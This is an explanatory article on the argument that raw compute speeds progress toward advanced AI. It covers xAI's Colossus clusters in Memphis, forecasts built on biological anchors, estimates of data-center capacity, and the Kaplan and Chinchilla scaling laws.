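# Does more computing power bring advanced AI sooner? The Colossus cluster and the brute-force argument

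## What is the brute-force argument?

The brute-force argument is that computing power sets the pace of artificial intelligence, so whoever spends far more on it than anyone else will reach advanced AI first, and sooner than anyone would have otherwise. Its best-known test is Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. A cluster is a large number of chips wired together to work on one job. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built Colossus in 2024. In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into the rocket company SpaceX (Fortune, 2026), and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

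Musk made the claim for Colossus before the machine was fully running. In July 2024, according to VentureBeat (2024), he wrote that the cluster would give xAI a "significant advantage" in training "the world's most powerful AI by every metric", with December of that year as the target. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* states the general principle that "Progress in AI is driven by compute", meaning the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. By December 2025, Musk expected xAI to own more AI compute within five years than everyone else combined, as Tom's Hardware reported. The same month, according to Shibu (2025), in *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*, he told employees that the company might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, as soon as 2026. In September 2026, according to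 IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026), he was aiming to join the industry's leaders within six months, which implies that the company was not yet among them.

### Training a model, and counting what it takes

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good, usually in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. During post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

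Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A computer's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would finish that training run in 10^5 seconds, a little over a day. A larger machine can finish the same training run faster or complete a larger one in the same time, and the brute-force argument is mostly about larger training runs.

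The owner of a cluster has to divide its computing power among several uses. Training compute is used to build a model, experiment compute to test ideas beforehand in smaller research runs, and inference compute to run the finished model for users, including when it reasons at length or works as an agent. The cluster's size limits how large a training run it can support in a given time, but the actual run may be much smaller if most of the chips are used for inference.

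Raw FLOP also miss something, because developers get better at using them. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Suppose a new training method achieves with one unit of compute what used to take three. Its compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the developer also makes the training run ten times larger, the new model has thirty times the effective compute of the old one:

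effective compute = training compute × cumulative gain from software progress

This makes the simplifying assumption that the gain is the same at every scale. But most forecasts track the product, and much of the dispute over Colossus is about which of the two factors matters more.

### The Bitter Lesson

The brute-force argument is older than the cluster, and it usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because the price of computation falls exponentially. Most researchers work as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case they could improve a program only by building in human knowledge. But over a period slightly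 longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it pulls ahead.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game complained that "brute force" may have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed theories of edges and shapes. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the people who built it in, but the gains then leveled off.

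This lesson is about which methods to bet on, and people sometimes use it to support claims it doesn't. Computation gets cheaper for everybody, so nothing in the essay implies that the richest laboratory will beat the second richest. The essay also contains no dates. Sutton does give ideas a role, since computation helped in speech and games once "a means was found to put it to good use", and the means he has in mind are search and learning. Still, the essay became the natural one to cite when xAI released Grok 3, the model it had built Colossus to train. Alberto Romero titled an article "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson", and Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, recounts that the headline sent at least one reader back to Sutton's essay.

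### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt to get from this lesson about methods to an estimated date. She asked in which year an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when anybody could pay for it.

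For the requirement she used the human brain as a proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to estimate what it took to "train" one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put most weight on a family of estimates with this form:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation a model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Her central value was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, centered on about 3 × 10^14. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is a few minutes at most for a program that answers customer calls, but could be years for a skill whose results take years to show. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of horizons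 needed to train a model with P parameters, with K and α estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments. The computing requirement is proportional to H, which was her largest source of uncertainty.

Other anchors skip the formula and count computation in nature directly. The full set looks like this:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
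| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
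| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that software progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The combined result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She settled on a median of 2050.

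Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, gives several reasons for basing a forecast on compute. Many algorithms that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computation to run them. Compute had also grown far more than algorithmic efficiency, and it has a unit of measurement, which "data" and "algorithms" do not. Epoch AI also calls training one giant model "an unusually brute-force approach to AI", so it treats the date this approach gives as a soft upper bound, because a cleverer route, if there is one, should arrive earlier.

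### What has to be true

Without the brains and the genomes, the argument needs three premises.

The brute-force argument requires capability to rise predictably with compute. The evidence for this is the scaling laws, fitted formulas in which a model's error shrinks by a steady fraction each time its inputs double. These laws don't establish how error relates to intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the relationship between what researchers can measure and the general ability they care about remains unclear.

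The argument also depends on money being able to buy compute. So far it has, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A rich newcomer can order chips but not insights, which is a large part of why the argument appeals to someone in Musk's position.

The argument also assumes that nothing else will run out first, whether training data, electricity, research ideas or political permission. This premise is the hardest to check in advance. Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of very early arrival because it left out unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. Experts also disagree about this premise. The "scaling maximalists", as Sarma and colleagues call them, expect more compute, with AI helping in the research, to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s, and regard better algorithms as incidental.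 "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning needs substantial new ideas before any amount of compute will be enough.

### Rivals, the field and the forecast

Even if all three premises are true, it matters what Colossus is supposed to have sped up. People make at least three claims about this, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The narrowest version of the argument is that a company can gain on its rivals by outspending them. Testing it means comparing xAI's models with its competitors' models, and its total compute with theirs, because owning the largest single cluster does not necessarily mean having the most compute. When xAI was planning its second site in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that the site would put xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic in compute but leave it well behind OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2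 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. A company can also climb the rankings without bringing advanced AI any closer, as xAI would if it took three years to build what OpenAI already has.

A broader claim is that the whole field moves faster because the world's total compute grows. This is the claim that Sutton and Cotra support. Whether Colossus contributes to that growth depends on whether another laboratory would have used the same chips if xAI had not bought them.

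Another claim is that a new cluster shortens timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some named level of capability. This claim needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the cluster, or what the forecaster assumed would happen. Suppose a forecaster expects the largest training run to grow fourfold every year and thinks advanced AI needs about a thousand times the compute of today's largest run. Five years of fourfold growth multiplies compute by 1,024, so the forecaster expects advanced AI in five years. If a company opens a record-breaking cluster a year later and trains a model with four times the previous record compute, the forecast date stays the same, because the forecaster had already counted on that growth. If the new record is only three times the old one, the date should move later. The date moves earlier only if compute grows faster than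 the forecaster assumed.

Something close to this happened to the biological anchors forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with what followed. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, came close on spending and chip prices, so they more or less foresaw the data-center boom that includes Colossus. Someone who held Cotra's forecast in 2020 therefore had little reason to revise it on hearing that a company had built an enormous cluster, though the news was a strong reason for anyone who had expected AI spending to level off to reconsider.

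Even so, her date now looks too late, mainly because software improved faster than expected. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, including software gains of about 30%. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because compute itself grew 3.6-fold and software gains closer to 200% made each unit of compute about 3 times as productive. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 instead of 2043.

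### The main counterargument

Critics of the brute-force argument usually agree that compute matters but deny that it matters most. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently it is used, so a threefold gain from better algorithms or data helps as much as a cluster three times the size, and may cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that such gains cut the compute needed for a given capability several times over each year, and suspects that much of the reduction comes from better data. Good ideas also spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the company spending the most will pull ahead. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun goes further and argues that today's language models lack any model of the world and cannot plan. If he is right,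 giving the same design more compute would not produce human-level intelligence. Defenders of brute force answer that software progress also requires a lot of compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and some of the best ideas only help in very large training runs.

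## How big is Colossus?

Colossus is two data centers in Memphis. xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 and began work on the much larger Colossus 2 the next year. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power and as much computing capacity as 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips.

IT power is the electricity that a data center's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. For scale, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The H100 is the chip that xAI first installed at Colossus 1. Later chips are faster, so Epoch AI counts a mixed collection in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak computing rate. Each of the newer Nvidia Blackwell chips in Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

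### The build-out

In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), two pages of its data-center directory, the group dates the growth of the sites. With the late-November estimate added, the history runs as follows:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
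| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

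xAI started building Colossus 1 in April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s in place by early September. It added 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s over the next five months, and 30,000 Blackwell chips in July 2025. The site has not grown since. Its capacity fell to an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents for a few weeks that autumn, because xAI had removed some of the old cooling equipment before the new cooling towers and a third electrical substation were ready. Anthropic now rents the whole site.

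Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The chips came in three batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000, so capacity doubled twice between October 2025 and June 2026.

### How xAI built it so fast

xAI saved time mainly by not waiting for a new building or for the electricity grid. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. In July 2024, according to Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computers, the site had only 8 MW of grid power, and its substation could supply 50 MW at most. The first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW. xAI made up much of the difference with portable generators that burn natural gas, and it used Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, to smooth out the load. By Nvidia's account the build took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

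xAI repeated the method at Colossus 2 on a larger scale. In March 2025 it bought a warehouse with a million square feet of floor space. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimated that within six months the company had installed 200 MW of cooling there, which had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their own site. For electricity, xAI bought a disused Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It rented turbines from a company called Solaris, ran power lines to the Memphis site and installed more Megapacks. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi because approval would come faster there.

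The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against the permit for Colossus 1's turbines. Lockwood notes that the Memphis area had already exceeded federal air-quality standards for three years in a row when the site opened.

### Measuring a data center from outside

No outsider can walk in and count the chips, so most of these figures are inferences. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually too large to hide. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group explains how it identifies the type of cooling unit in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It then calculates:

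IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. At Colossus 2, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 about two weeks later. Both groups concluded that the chillers could support around 200 MW.

The method can produce estimates that are far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The true capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it, but where Epoch AI had another figure to check against, its cooling estimates came to between 77% and 118% of that figure. Permits also help,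 because a company that wants to run gas turbines or backup generators has to tell local authorities how many it plans to install and how large they are.

A more reliable method starts from the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers other computing equipment. Epoch AI can use this formula for Colossus because the owner has published chip counts, first in Musk's posts and then in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. SpaceX described its first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers' power, so it multiplies 210 MW by 1.14 to get the 239 MW in the table. The same calculation gives 946 MW for June 2026, from 830 MW of servers.

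The June figure therefore depends on SpaceX's description of an expansion that it had only planned when it filed. Epoch AI used outside evidence to check that the company had carried out the expansion. By June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, so three partly independent estimates agree to within about 10%.

The costs are less certain because Epoch AI doesn't have xAI's accounts. It multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt ($26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities), which gives the $47 billion for late November. xAI may have paid less. In a draft of its S-1, SpaceX put the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt and then deleted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure can't include the chips, since Epoch AI's model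 allows $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking alone. If it covers everything else, adding it to Epoch AI's $26 million puts the first two clusters at about $14 billion together, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion.

### The gigawatt announcement

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed the 1*. Epoch AI quickly disagreed. Its satellite images, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, showed only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the planned 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

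Cooling of 350 MW would support about 160,000 Blackwell chips, given the power each one needs. Epoch AI's directory puts the number in operation that month at only 110,000, with 239 MW of IT power.

Musk might have meant total power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes by default that total power is about 1.4 times IT power for companies of this kind. By that measure, Colossus 2 would have had about 0.33 GW in January, less than 0.7 GW in April and 1.3 GW in June. If he did mean total power, the announcement was three to five months early. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power alone did not pass a gigawatt until November.

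That is a short delay for a construction project of this size, and Colossus 2 did get there, but the delay is a reason to treat the company's later numbers as targets. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX planned to have 10 GW in 2027 and has since raised the figure to about 13 GW. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW, but they found only 3.6 GW under construction. For comparison, the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers, across all companies, have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

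### From chips to training compute

The brute-force argument is about FLOP, so the chip counts need converting. The compute available for a training run is:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that it stores each number in 16 binary digits. Utilization is the share of this peak that a training run achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. With 100,000 H100s, 40% utilization and 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the result is:

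10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in the same 90 days, and the late-November capacity would perform about 4.6 × 10^27.

These are rough figures. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use, so the same chips might deliver up to twice as much computation. The figures also depend on the assumed run length and utilization.

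Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The original Colossus could have supplied about 15 times that much compute in three months. As of June, Colossus 2 could have supplied GPT-4's training compute in about 13 hours.

Larger models have followed. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^26 and Grok 3 about 3 × 10^26. Three months of training on all of Colossus 2, as it stood in June, would use nearly seven times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Companies seldom publish their training compute, though, so larger runs may well exist.

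### Why one run rarely uses the whole site

A company with enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP won't necessarily do one. OpenAI released GPT-5 after GPT-4.5 but seems to have trained it with about a sixth as much compute.

One reason is that experiments and inference compete with training for the same chips. Outside customers can use some of them too. SpaceX told investors in its S-1 that it was selling capacity at Colossus 2 to other companies while training a model there (quoted in Willison, 2026).

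Colossus 2 added chips in stages over more than a year, so a training run that started in January 2026 could begin with only a quarter of the chips the site had in June. Equipment also breaks down and sits idle. Epoch AI finds that average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity across the data centers it follows.

Chips exchange results constantly during training, so a building full of them works as one training cluster only if its network is fast enough. Lockwood mentions rumors that the four 25,000-chip halls of the original Colossus were not designed to run as a single system. Even if that was true in 2024, xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 chips by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing, describes Colossus 2 as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". If so, the whole site could in principle work on one model, but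 this seems unlikely to happen often because outside customers use some of it.

### Colossus among its rivals

By late November 2026 the five largest AI data centers by computing capacity were these, according to Epoch AI:

| Data center | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
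| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 45% more computing capacity than the runner-up. Its lead in power is smaller and very recent. As late as November 6, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first in power and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. New Carlisle has less computing capacity than Abilene because it uses Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, 2026). New Carlisle has about a third less computing capacity per megawatt than Colossus 2.

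The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates that about one in five of its power figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4, which is enough to reorder the table. Colossus 2's lead may also be temporary. It ranks fifth by planned size, and the largest site would be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2,263 MW in 2028.

### Was it ahead of the trend?

The largest AI machines were growing quickly before Colossus. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 MW. Colossus 1 reached 280 MW in early 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 20 times as much, or a doubling roughly every 16 months. Computing capacity rose faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

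For the period since Colossus 1 opened, Epoch AI has fitted a trend to the computing capacity of the largest single site. It grows 3.3-fold a year, which means that it doubles about every seven months. A site's lead over this trend can be put in months:

lead in months = 12 × log(actual capacity ÷ trend capacity) ÷ log(3.3)

| Date | Colossus (larger site) | Trend | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
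| February 2025 | 200,000 | 170,000 | about 1.5 months |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 830,000 | about 3 months |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,400,000 | less than a month |

So Colossus was ahead of the trend at its best moments, by three months at most, and behind it in between. When Musk made his gigawatt announcement in January 2026, Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents. The trend was at about 510,000, which put Colossus 2 six months behind, and New Carlisle was the largest site at the time. Colossus 2 did not reach 510,000 until about April. If all 550,000 Blackwell chips had been running in January, as the announcement implied, Colossus 2 would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and been ten months ahead of the trend.

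Even the three-month lead of June 2026 is hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI expects its opening dates for record-holding sites to be right to within three months, and its capacity estimates to within a factor of 1.3, about 80% of the time. SpaceX's chip counts make the estimates for Colossus more accurate than that, but the trend itself is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for such errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Colossus 1 also set two of the records that Epoch AI used to fit the trend, so the comparison is partly circular.

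In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no other site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Colossus 2 will grow to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. That would still be slightly below the trend, which reaches about 1.9 million by then.

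## What does extra compute buy, according to scaling laws?

Scaling laws predict that training a language model with ten times the compute will remove about 30% of the avoidable error in its predictions, and that another tenfold increase will remove about 30% of what remains. They are the best evidence that a cluster like Colossus can produce a better model, but they also show that each further improvement takes much more compute than the last.

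### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The error in these laws is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17%.

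Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a simple relationship between loss and compute:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling C lowers the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by 11%. The pattern held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. For a company choosing between more chips and cleverer network shapes, this was a good reason to buy chips. But Kaplan and colleagues added that the curve must eventually flatten, because the loss cannot fall to zero.

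Kaplan's team also advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger models. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice turned out to be wrong. Developers normally adjust a model's parameters by smaller and smaller amounts as training nears its end. The team used one schedule for all its models and measured their performance partway through, when the adjustments were still large, so it underestimated how well a model could do in a shorter run with a schedule set for that length.

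Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), matching the training schedule to the length of each run. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the better split between model size and text improved performance without extra compute.

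The formula from the same work is the one that people usually mean by "the Chinchilla scaling law":

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink, and A and B set their scale.

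| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots on a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents were too heavily rounded. One symptom was that the original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, which matches how Chinchilla was trained.

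### What ten times the compute does to the loss

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. For any given C, a developer can make the model larger or train it on more text, and one split gives the lowest loss. If the developer always chooses that split, the reducible loss, meaning everything above E, follows this rule:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original exponents, the power is −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, which is about 0.70. The corrected exponents give a power of about −0.18 and a reduction of 34%. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), based on a different collection of web text, gives 33%. The fits differ more about how much reducible loss there is:

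| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, original fit | Reducible loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.221 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| 10^28 | 0.054 | 0.028 |

In every row, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so a company that can afford the increase knows roughly what it will gain before it starts. But the absolute gain shrinks. In the original fit, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.066. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 lowers it by half as much and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute by the original fit, or about 50 times by the corrected one.

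This matters for the narrow version of the brute-force argument, in which a company outspends its rivals. In June 2026 Colossus 2 had about 11 times the computing capacity that Colossus 1 started with, enough to cut the reducible loss by about 31% in a run of the same length. But in late November Colossus 2 had only 45% more capacity than the next-largest data center. If each owner devoted its whole site to one run and used the same methods, that lead would lower the reducible loss by about 6%.

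### What developers use now

The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas are now mainly of historical interest. A scaling law describes one training recipe, so developers fit a new one whenever they change their methods or data. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods, then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. The fit showed that the new recipe could reach the same capabilities as Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A rival still using the old recipe would need a cluster more than ten times larger to keep up.

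The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is also a much weaker guide than it used to be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio hardly changes with scale, because α and β are nearly equal. But the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model, and leading developers spend more on running their models than on training them. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so it is often the better choice.

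Extrapolation is a more serious problem when using these formulas to predict what Colossus can do. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting larger ones. The formula fit the smaller runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at fixed compute, their largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the figure for 10^27 FLOP in the table above is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 300,000. The general pattern of steady percentage gains is much more trustworthy than the third decimal place of the figures in the table.

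### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what a model can do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, much of which is easy to predict. A small drop in the loss might come from slightly better guesses about punctuation or from learning to follow a mathematical proof.

Test scores are closer to what people care about, but they don't rise smoothly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They assumed that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

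score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant s determines how steep the curve is. While a benchmark is far too hard for the available models, a large gain in capability barely changes the score. As models improve further, the score climbs quickly and then levels off near 100%. Someone who watches only one benchmark could therefore mistake steady progress for a stall, then a breakthrough, then another stall. Ho and colleagues avoid much of this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

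The research organization METR estimates a more concrete measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

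Isolating the effect of compute on the time horizon requires holding the training methods fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms and data. For Llama, the researchers measured time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They also estimated horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

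This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines, and the lines for different families and benchmarks had similar slopes. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The lines leveled off somewhat at the top.

Part of the leveling-off may come from Meta's use of the same text to train the Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which gave the smallest about 50 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have achieved each model's loss. With this adjustment, R² rose to 0.949. They don't regard the result as decisive, since it is based on only two model families and some of the curvature remained.

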